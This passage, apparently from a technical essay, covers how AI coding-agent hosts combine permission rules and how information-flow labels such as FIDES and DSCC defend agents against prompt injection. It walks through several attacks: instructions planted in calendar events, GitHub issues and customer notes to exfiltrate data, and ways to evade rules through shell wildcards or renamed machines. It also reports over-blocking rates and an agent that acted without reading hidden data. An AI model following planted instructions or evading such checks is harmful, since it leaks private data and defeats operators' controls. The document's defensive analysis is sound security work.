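Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule, and a denial in any settings file overrides permissions in all the others. Other settings, such as the choice of model, come from the highest-ranked source that sets them. According to Anthropic, the organisation's managed settings rank first, followed by the command line, the user's own settings for the project, the project's shared settings and the user's general settings. A ranking makes sense for preferences, because no model is stricter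 than another. For a few security settings, though, a stricter value from a lower-ranked source overrides the organisation's.

The strict order has exceptions. Users can install add-ons called mods, which can approve calls. If the machine has no managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve even a call that a deny rule refuses. If an organisation manages the machine, the denial stands by default, but the organisation can change that. An administrator can also make managed settings the only settings source of permission rules. This stops employees from adding permissions, but presumably also discards any denials they wrote to protect themselves.

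Claude Code applies a downloaded project's ask and deny rules at once, but applies its allow rules only after the user has agreed to trust the folder. This follows from the mathematics above, since a stranger's deny rule can't loosen any restrictions. Codex ignores all rules from an untrusted project, including those that would only block commands.

In Codex, an administrator's command rules can only prompt the user or forbid the command. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* says that these rules merge with the user's rules and that the most restrictive decision wins. Ordinary settings are combined differently, as in Claude Code. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that when several project files set the same value, the file closest to the working directory wins, which is a form of "most specific".

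Codex also lets administrators write different requirements for different groups of employees. An employee who belongs to two groups gets only the first matching set, which could surprise administrators. If the first set restricts only file access and the second restricts approvals, the approval restrictions don't apply to that employee. Merging the sets and using the strictest value for each setting would avoid this.

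An administrator's rules can also fail to load. As of mid-2026, if Codex had no valid stored copy of the requirements that an organisation manages online and couldn't download them, it continued as if the administrator had set none. Refusing to start would be safer, but it would stop employees from using Codex during an outage.

Gemini CLI calculates a number for each rule and follows the highest that matches:

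final priority = tier + (priority / 1000).

The priority runs from 0 to 999. Google's table gives built-in rules tier 1, extensions 2, users 4 and administrators 5. Tier 3, for projects, wasn't working when Google wrote the page, and the page's worked examples use lower numbers for some tiers, but the ranking is the same. A user's rule can score at most 4.999 and an administrator's at least 5.000, so the administrator's rule always wins. Administrators can therefore loosen a user's restrictions as well as tighten them. If an employee's rule denies deletion and the administrator's allows it, the agent can delete rows.

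Fewer people now use this system. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Gemini CLI would stop serving individual subscribers and free users on 18 June 2026, though it remains available to companies with a licence and users with paid API keys. For its replacement, Antigravity CLI, the independent wiki enola.dev lists the order of precedence as deny, ask, allow. If that is right, Google has moved from ranking rules by who wrote them to applying the strictest rule that matches.

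In Docker's software for running agents, the safety mode that the user has chosen takes precedence over an "ask" rule written by the agent's author. One reason for giving the user more weight is that the author may be a stranger whose configuration the user downloaded. But an author who knows that a tool is dangerous can't use "ask" to guarantee that the user is prompted.

Mozilla avoids most conflicts in Firefox's assistant because its policies have few authors and rarely do anything except deny calls. The first policy that denies a call blocks it, so the order of the policies affects which reason appears in the log but not whether the call runs. Mozilla still advises authors not to write overlapping policies.

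### Exceptions that the administrator permits

Strictest-wins blocks the call on the 40 test rows, which is probably the wrong result. The administrator wanted to protect live customers, and nobody needs the test rows. The developer can't fix this with an allow rule, and letting developers override administrators in general would make the ban worthless.

The administrator can instead delegate a limited right to make exceptions. Let B be the calls that the administrator bans, G the calls for which the administrator lets the developer decide, and E the calls that the developer exempts. The ban then covers

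B \ (G ∩ E),

that is, every banned call except those that are in both G and E. Even if the developer exempts everything, the calls outside G remain banned. The developer can loosen the rule, but only within limits that the administrator has set.

For the employee's company, G could contain calls that meet all these conditions:

- The customer assistant makes the call, and no other agent.
- The call deletes at most 100 rows, and every row carries the test mark.
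- The employee has approved this particular list of rows.
- The date is before the end of the quarter, when the exception lapses.

The developer then exempts rows left over from finished tests. If the 40 rows qualify, the administrator's answer changes from "deny" to "ask", while the developer and employee still answer "allow". The strictest answer is now "ask", so the host shows the employee the 40 rows and deletes them if the employee agrees. The earlier click on "always allow" doesn't count, because the administrator requires approval for these rows. If the model includes Testa's row, the call falls outside G and the host denies it, whatever the developer or employee has allowed.

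If the agent also had a tool for editing rows, it could misuse the exception by putting the test mark on Testa's record and then deleting the record. The administrator therefore needs to know who can set the mark before relying on it.

Codex offers a small exception of this kind. An administrator can restrict agents to reading files on most machines but let them write on development machines, which Codex recognises by name. The administrator writes both rules, so this isn't delegation to a developer, but the weakness is the same. OpenAI warns that a machine's name isn't authenticated proof of which machine it is, so an employee who can rename a laptop might get the looser rule.

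XACML can express the delegated version because its algorithms nest. An inner group could use permit-overrides to combine the administrator's ban with the developer's exception, which is restricted to test rows. An outer group would then use deny-overrides to combine that result with everyone else's rules. Claude Code has no such nesting, so the administrator would have to narrow the ban or put the logic in a hook.

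### Rules that refer to different facts

Before the host can combine the five parties' rules, it has to find out which ones apply to the call. The rules refer to different facts. "Destructive" describes a tool, "production" describes a database and "test row" describes a record. The call contains only a tool name, an environment and 40 row numbers. If the host can't connect a rule to the call, the rule never matches, and its author appears to have no view on the call.

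Claude Code shows how easily this can happen. An administrator's settings file can deny an MCP tool by name but can't include a condition on its arguments, because Claude Code skips such rules when it loads the file. A ban on production deletions would have to become a ban on `delete_records` everywhere, including in staging, or else a hook. (A deny rule passed on the command line can check an argument, but only for that session.)

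Gemini CLI can match a text pattern in a tool's arguments, so the administrator could write the rule there:

```toml
[[rule]]
mcpName = "customers"
toolName = "delete_records"
argsPattern = '"environment":"production"'
decision = "deny"
priority = 500
```

It still couldn't check the test mark, which is in the database, not in the call. Gemini CLI's rules can also refer to the provider's annotations, but a rule matches only if the values it lists are present. A rule that denies every tool with `destructiveHint = true` would therefore seem to miss tools whose providers left the hint out, even though hosts are supposed to treat those tools as destructive under the protocol. Google warns that an underscore in a server's name can make security rules fail silently, because the software parses the end of the name incorrectly.

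Shell commands cause similar problems. If an administrator's Codex rule forbids `rm`, which deletes files, Codex splits the command `git add . && rm -rf /` in two, checks each part, and applies the strictest result. But if the script contains a variable or a wildcard, Codex treats the whole script as one call to the shell program, and a rule about `rm` no longer matches. One of OpenAI's sample configurations handles this by asking the user to approve every direct call to a shell. Anthropic says that a deny rule for a command isn't a security boundary around the program, since the agent can start the same program in another way.

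Rules can also cover more than their authors intended. In Antigravity, a user allowed the agent to read files in a folder and set writing to "always ask". The user complained in a post on Google's forum, *Permission Implicit Coverage (write_file overriding explicit read_file) & Endless Spinning UI Bug*, that permission to write includes permission to read, so the stricter "ask" applied to reading as well. Including reading is reasonable when a rule grants write access, because someone who may write to a file can usually also read it, but it makes less sense when a rule restricts writing, since a user who wants to approve every change may not want to approve every read.

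For the employee's company, the simplest fix may be to put the missing fact into the tool's name. The provider could offer a second tool, `delete_test_records`, whose server refuses to delete any row without the test mark. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both support rules that match a tool's name, so an administrator could ban `delete_records` and set the new tool to "ask". The administrator doesn't need to write a rule about the mark, because the provider knows how to check it. This works for a few important distinctions, but a provider can't offer a separate tool for every fact a customer's rule might mention.

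### Checking a set of rules with a solver

When rules have many conditions, people can overlook combinations that let a forbidden call through. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives all rules a shared vocabulary and searches it for such combinations before deployment. The vocabulary consists of facts about a call, termed records, each with a fixed set of possible values. Ordinary code fills in some facts, such as whether the tool sends data out. A language model fills in others, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A third group combines the first two with AND, OR and NOT.

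ActGov has three layers of rules. One lists the tools and resources the user's task needs, another contains bans that hold for every task, and the third sets conditions for doubtful cases. A call runs only if the task's permissions cover it and it breaks none of the other rules, so the strictest rule applies and ActGov refuses calls by default.

A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and attacks that succeeded. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, then looks for a counterexample to each safety requirement A:

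∃ r, v : Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

The check searches for a legal combination of facts r for which the rules P give a decision v that breaks the requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. ActGov deploys the rule set only when no requirement has a counterexample.

The employee's deletion could use three facts with three values each:

| Fact | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Database | test, live, unknown |
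| Rows with the test mark | all, some, none |
| Approval of these rows | given now, given earlier, none |

Suppose the requirement is that no unmarked row is deleted outside a test database. The drafted rules deny deletion if the database is live and some row lacks the mark, but otherwise allow it after a new approval. The solver would return the combination "unknown, none, given now", in which the rules allow deleting unmarked rows from a database that may well be live. The author would then change the rules to treat an unknown database as live. A person could check all 27 combinations here by hand, but not the more than one billion combinations of 30 yes-or-no facts.

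Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, in which agents often have to take legitimate instructions from outside sources. They divided the test cases in half and used one half to develop the rules, with people reviewing the drafts. These are the results on the other half:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with ActGov | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
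|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 61.7% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9% → 0.0% | 85.7% → 71.4% |
| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% → 0.0% | 85.7% → 73.5% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0.0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
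| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 3.6% → 0.0% | 65.3% → 61.2% |

ActGov stopped nearly every attack, but on AgentDojo it led three of the four models to complete 12 to 14 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. Progent, the earlier system that checks tool names and arguments, did better than ActGov on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-pro, completing 81.6% of tasks and letting 0.8% of attacks through. On AgentDyn, with the same model, Progent completed only 21.7% of tasks and ActGov completed 60.0%. ActGov had an advantage on AgentDyn, because only ActGov had used the other half of that benchmark to develop its rules.

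Human review and plentiful examples may matter a lot. When Zhang and colleagues removed the review, halved the examples and allowed five rounds of revision instead of ten, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 53.3% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks with rules it had written itself. With rules written by two weaker models, it completed 31.7% and 28.3%. The attack success rate stayed below 1% in all three cases, so the weaker models had mostly written rules that blocked too much.

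The solver's proof also depends on the facts it is given. If the language model wrongly records that every row has the test mark, the rules will allow Testa's deletion, and the proof will still be valid. A company could reduce this risk by having ordinary code read the mark from the database. It would also need someone to write the safety requirements, since the solver can't detect a danger that no requirement covers. An administrator could write these and leave the detailed rules to developers, and the solver would then check any delegated exceptions against the requirements. ActGov didn't test rules from several parties in this way.

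Rules developed for one set of tools also transferred badly to another. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the agent completed 10.0% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, compared with 76.7% without ActGov. With rules developed on AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% of AgentDojo's, compared with 87.8% without ActGov. No attacks succeeded in either test. However, a company that connected a new server would probably have to develop its rules again before the agent could do much with the new tools.

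## Combining rules across several tools in one task

The employee may search the customer database and send email, so every party could reasonably allow both `query_customers` and `send_email`. But if a customer's notes contain an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address, the two allowed calls together can give the list to a stranger. Applying the strictest answer to each call doesn't prevent this, because nobody objects to either call on its own.

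No single provider can declare this risk. The provider of `query_customers` doesn't know whether the agent also has a mail tool, and the mail provider doesn't know where the text of a message came from. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when the agent used several tools. The testers were looking for flaws of this kind, so the share among all vulnerabilities is probably lower.

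### Three conditions for data theft

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. An attacker who controls any of that content can try to make the model fetch the private data and send it. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which researchers put an instruction for the agent in a Google Calendar event. The agent read it through a calendar server and also had a tool that could run code on the user's machine.

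In the employee's assistant, `query_customers` meets two of the conditions, because the rows are private and strangers can write in the notes field. `send_email` meets the third. Without the mail tool, a planted instruction couldn't make the agent email the list to anyone, but it could still make the agent delete live rows.

A single server can also meet all three conditions. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub's MCP server. The attacker opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent that can read both repositories then posts the private information as a public comment.

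A host could refuse to run any agent that meets all three conditions, but that would rule out the employee's assistant, which needs to read customer records and send mail. To let it do both, the host has to track which data the assistant has read and where that data is going.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control does this with data labels, which record how secret and how trustworthy a piece of data is. In the employee's task, it would work like this:

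1. The host labels the employee's request as trusted.
2. `query_customers` returns the rows. Its server marks them as confidential, with the company's staff as the only permitted readers, and marks the notes as untrusted.
3. The host gives the rows to the model. It can't tell which of them will influence the model's next output, so it gives that output the strictest combination of all the labels in the model's input.
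4. The model proposes an email to an outside address. The host finds that the recipient isn't a permitted reader and refuses the call.

If the model translates or paraphrases the customer list, the new text might get past a filter that searches outgoing mail for customer names, but the label stays on it.

If Rᵢ is the set of people who may read source i, the permitted readers of anything the model derives from n sources are

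R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ,

and the host allows a message only if all its recipients are in R. This also prevents accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft, Alex's agent answers his unread mail. Priya has sent him the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written too. After the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its output are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without approval.

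A rule about who may read data doesn't stop a planted instruction from making the agent delete live customer records. To prevent that, the host needs another rule, which allows a tool call with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted has influenced the model. But the customers' notes are untrusted, so once the agent has read them, this rule also blocks the deletion that the employee requested.

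### How FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the model

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft research system that reduces this problem by hiding untrusted data from the model. When a tool result contains data less trusted than what the model has already read, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

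In the employee's task, the model would see the row numbers and test marks, which come from the company's own system, but would see a name such as `#notes_1` in place of each note. It could propose the deletion without reading any untrusted text. If the summary had to mention the notes, the main model could ask a second model, which has no tools, to summarise them. FIDES would store the result under another name, and the main model would pass that name to `send_email`. The host can require that the recipient come from a trusted source and still allow untrusted text in the body.

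A planted note could still corrupt the summary, for instance with an instruction for the second model to leave it blank, but it couldn't determine the recipient or add another call.

Sometimes the agent needs to know what is in the hidden text before it can decide what to do. Suppose the employee wants the agent to alert the support team if any note contains a complaint. FIDES can limit the second model to a yes-or-no answer and show that answer to the main model. An attacker might change the answer, but a yes or no can't carry an email address or a new instruction. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source while rejecting free text. CaMeL, by contrast, fixes its plan before the agent reads anything.

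The guarantee covers data that the agent passes along directly, but not what someone can infer from the agent's actions. If the agent posts a public notice only when a customer owes money, anyone who sees the notice learns about the debt, even if the text contains nothing confidential.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the numbers of successful attacks, after they removed cases that they considered harmless or wrongly scored:

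| System | Without label rules | With label rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 |
| Agent that first drops tools it doesn't need | 20 | Not tested |
| Agent that never sees untrusted results | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without the rules, FIDES did about as well as dropping unneeded tools, because the main model could still request the hidden text and then follow it. Adding the rules stopped the remaining attacks.

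The zeros are weak evidence that a company would label its data correctly. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to decide which fields to distrust before it sees an attack. If it wrongly marks a field as trusted, FIDES would treat an instruction in that field like any other trusted text.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

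Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for Agent Framework in May 2026, initially for Python only. Data can be trusted or untrusted, and it has one of three levels of secrecy: public, private or user identity, which covers personal data and passwords. The developer of the employee's assistant could set these limits:

```python
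@tool(additional_properties={"accepts_untrusted": False})
async def delete_records(environment: str, rows: list[int]) -> dict: ...

@tool(additional_properties={"max_allowed_confidentiality": "public"})
async def send_email(recipient: str, body: str) -> dict: ...
```

If `query_customers` marks its rows as private, the second limit stops the agent from mailing them to an outsider. It also stops the agent from mailing a summary to the employee's manager, because the limit applies to the mail tool regardless of recipient. The developer could get around this with two mail tools, one that accepts only company addresses and may carry private data, and another for all other addresses.

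When a call breaks a limit, the framework can block it or ask the user, showing the label that caused the problem. Developers can also turn enforcement off at first and read the log to see what the rules would have blocked.

Microsoft's May announcement says that unlabelled tool results count as trusted and public by default, but its documentation says untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. The documented default does fail closed against planted instructions, but not against leaks of confidential data. If the developer forgot to label `query_customers`, the customer list would count as public, and the limit on `send_email` would allow it to be emailed out. A developer who handles confidential data should probably change the default from public to private.

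The labels also work only if nobody has tampered with the software that checks them. Microsoft reported in November 2026 that someone had uploaded two unauthorised versions of the framework's Python package, both containing code that steals credentials. Code that steals credentials directly makes no tool call for FIDES to check. The two versions are no longer available. Microsoft also took the framework's code repository offline and had no date for restoring it.

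### Who has to supply labels and limits

| What the system needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Which parts of a result outsiders can write | Tool provider, who knows where each field comes from |
| How secret the data is | Administrator for company data, user for personal data |
| Which tools send data out | Tool provider |
| Who may receive which data | Administrator, or the provider where the service keeps its own list of members |
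| Labels that stay with the data between calls | Platform, in the host |
| Permission to remove a label | Someone entitled to disclose the data |

Schneider and colleagues recommend a similar division inside a company. A central security team would define secrecy levels and set minimum requirements, and each tool's developers would write its policy within them.

Microsoft has worked with GitHub on a version in which the provider supplies the labels. GitHub's MCP server can label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. It sends these labels in MCP's `_meta` field. An experimental setting in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, keeps a running label for the session and enforces rules for some of GitHub's tools. The repository labels are approximate because a private repository can contain outside text, such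 as a customer's bug report that an employee pasted in.

Other servers need more work. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to their results, but for each tool someone has to describe the output format, write a function that assigns labels, and choose or write a policy. A host could also derive rough labels from existing information, for example by treating results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. That would correctly mark the customer list as private but fail to mark the notes as untrusted, because `query_customers` is annotated as closed-world.

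Someone also has to be able to remove labels, or the company could never send a customer list to its auditor. Microsoft gives an example rule for posting to a channel in Teams, its chat program:

- If nothing untrusted has influenced the call, the agent may post.
- Otherwise, it may post if every member of the channel is a permitted reader.
- If some members aren't, the host shows the user who would gain access and asks for approval.

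The first condition prevents a planted instruction from removing a label. It also treats every disclosure in a trusted session as deliberate, even though the model may have picked the wrong channel. And it lets the user disclose anything the agent can read, which is reasonable for the user's own notes but not for a company's customer list. For company data, the administrator would also need to limit who may receive it.

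### Labels on MCP tool results

SEP-1913, the proposal on trust and sensitivity, would give MCP a standard way to label data. The labels would apply to each result instead of the whole tool, so `query_customers` could return test rows with a mild label and live customers' records with a strict one.

Model Context Protocol (2026) summarises how these annotations would accumulate over a session. Sensitivity can rise but never fall, a true-or-false hint stays true once any result has set it, and the list of sources keeps growing. If result t has sensitivity rₜ, hint bₜ and sources aₜ, the session's values become

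sₜ = max(sₜ₋₁, rₜ), hₜ = hₜ₋₁ ∨ bₜ, Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ ∪ aₜ.

After the search, the employee's session would be marked sensitive, and the customer database would be on its list of sources. If the agent then read a public web page, the session would stay sensitive and the page would be added to the list. A host could use this information to block outside mail for the rest of the session. Tracking the session as a whole is coarser than FIDES, which labels individual values and can keep some of them from the model.

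The host also has to know which tools can send data out. `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish between tools that read from outside and tools that send data there. Model Context Protocol mentions another possible annotation, `egressHint`, that would mark only the tools that send data.

SEP-1913 was still a draft in mid-July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's list, and the protocol revision later that month did not include it. In March, the protocol's maintainers still listed whether results should carry annotations at all as an open question. A developer, kapil8811, has proposed code for a Python reference version in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*.

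Even if MCP adopts the proposal, each server will write its own labels. Suppose the customer database's server labels live records as harmless. The accumulation rules can't correct this, because they only combine the servers' labels, and no other server has handled the records. The host would let the agent mail the records out unless something else had already raised the session's sensitivity.

A label that overstates sensitivity is safer than one that understates it, but it can still be a nuisance. Because sensitivity never falls, one server that marks everything as top secret could stop the agent from sending any mail for the rest of the session. The host should be able to show the user which server's label caused this, so the user can disconnect that server.

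If a server sends no label, the host has to choose a default. Treating unlabelled results as harmless gives careless and dishonest providers an easy way around the rules, while treating them as secret and untrusted would block much ordinary work until most servers send labels. An administrator could avoid both problems by assigning labels in a gateway for the few servers that hold the company's confidential data.

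### Checking a set of tools before the task starts

Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose a system that can reject a dangerous combination before the agent runs any tool. Their Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC) gives each tool a policy and combines the policies of all the tools in a session:

| Part of each tool's policy | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Security controls, each set to allow, restrict or deny | The strictest setting for each control |
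| Level of data: public, internal, confidential or restricted | The highest level |
| Ban on sending data outside | In force if any tool has it |
| Network zones where the tool may run | Only the zones that all tools share |
| Maximum length of a session | The shortest |

Each policy also states whether the tool sends data out. Adding another tool can never loosen the combined policy, just as when a host takes the strictest answer on one call. Comparing tools only in pairs can miss a conflict. If three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, every pair shares a zone, but no zone is open to all three.

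DSCC has two modes. In the default clearance mode, every tool must be approved for the most secret data in the session. Taint mode drops this requirement but still keeps confidential data away from tools that send data out. While the agent works, a second phase records the labels of the data it actually reads and ends the session if a later call would break a rule.

The researchers wrote 16 policies for 32 tools and checked every combination of two or three policies:

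| Combination | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |

The researchers acknowledge that these percentages depend on how they distributed the 16 policies among the four levels. The percentages don't measure how many attacks DSCC would stop or how many legitimate tasks it would block, because no agent carried out any tasks.

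The email policy was incompatible with all 15 others in both modes. An agent with the employee's three tools would never start, even if it only had to email the manager to say that 40 test rows were gone.

The researchers illustrated the second phase with three made-up sessions. In the harmless one, an agent reads public documents, queries a product catalogue and posts a summary to Slack. The first phase should have rejected this agent under the paper's policies, because the database tool is approved for confidential data and the Slack tool sends data out. Since the first phase rates tools by the most secret data they might handle, it would often reject agents before the second phase could make its finer distinctions.

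### When labels spread to everything

The main objection to data labels is that they spread until the agent can do nothing useful. Everything the model writes after reading an untrusted note is labeled untrusted, and each further source can only make the combined label stricter. If the labels list permitted readers, an agent that has read emails from 20 people who weren't copied on each other's messages may produce output that only its own user can read.

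The FIDES tests show how large this effect can be. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Label rules, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Label rules with FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, label rules alone cut task completion from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. FIDES did worse in travel, where the rules let many tools run even after the agent had read untrusted data. Hiding that data therefore helped little, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over an ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Newer models may do better.

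Even with better models, security rules will block some legitimate tasks, because some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues classified about 43% of banking and Slack tasks as ones where the right next step depends on what the agent reads. One example is paying a bill using the details in it, which CaMeL's policy can also block. The researchers consider it correct to block such tasks, but a user who wants the bill paid would presumably prefer that the agent ask first.

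Hiding data can also lead the model to guess. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the model picked a transaction because the amount was high and changed the password without reading that transaction's description. This broke no rule, since the amounts were trusted.

There are several other ways to limit the spread:

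- The host can trace which inputs actually influenced an answer and generate the answer again from those alone. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work on this, but didn't use it in FIDES.
- The model can learn about the labels and plan around them. In one Slack task, it listed all channels although the user had already named the right one, and the untrusted list then restricted what it could do next.
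- A program that detects planted instructions can check a document and mark it as trusted. The protection is then only as reliable as the detector.
- The host can start a fresh session for each part of a task. Alex's agent could answer Marco without having read Priya's figures, but this doesn't work for a task that has to combine the two.

Schneider and colleagues likewise suggest dividing long tasks into smaller ones with fewer tools. For the employee, one session could delete the rows and another could send the summary. But somebody has to carry the summary from the first session to the second, and if its label isn't carried over too, the split only hides the flow that the rules were meant to control.

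They also defend strict rules with an argument like the one for fail-safe defaults, that a company can correct a wrong refusal but can't take back data that has left the company. This is a good reason to accept occasional refusals, but the argument is weaker when the rules stop half of an agent's ordinary tasks, because people may then switch the rules off, as many do with permission prompts. Strict labels are therefore easiest to justify for a few kinds of data, such as customer records, and for the few tools that can send that data outside the company.
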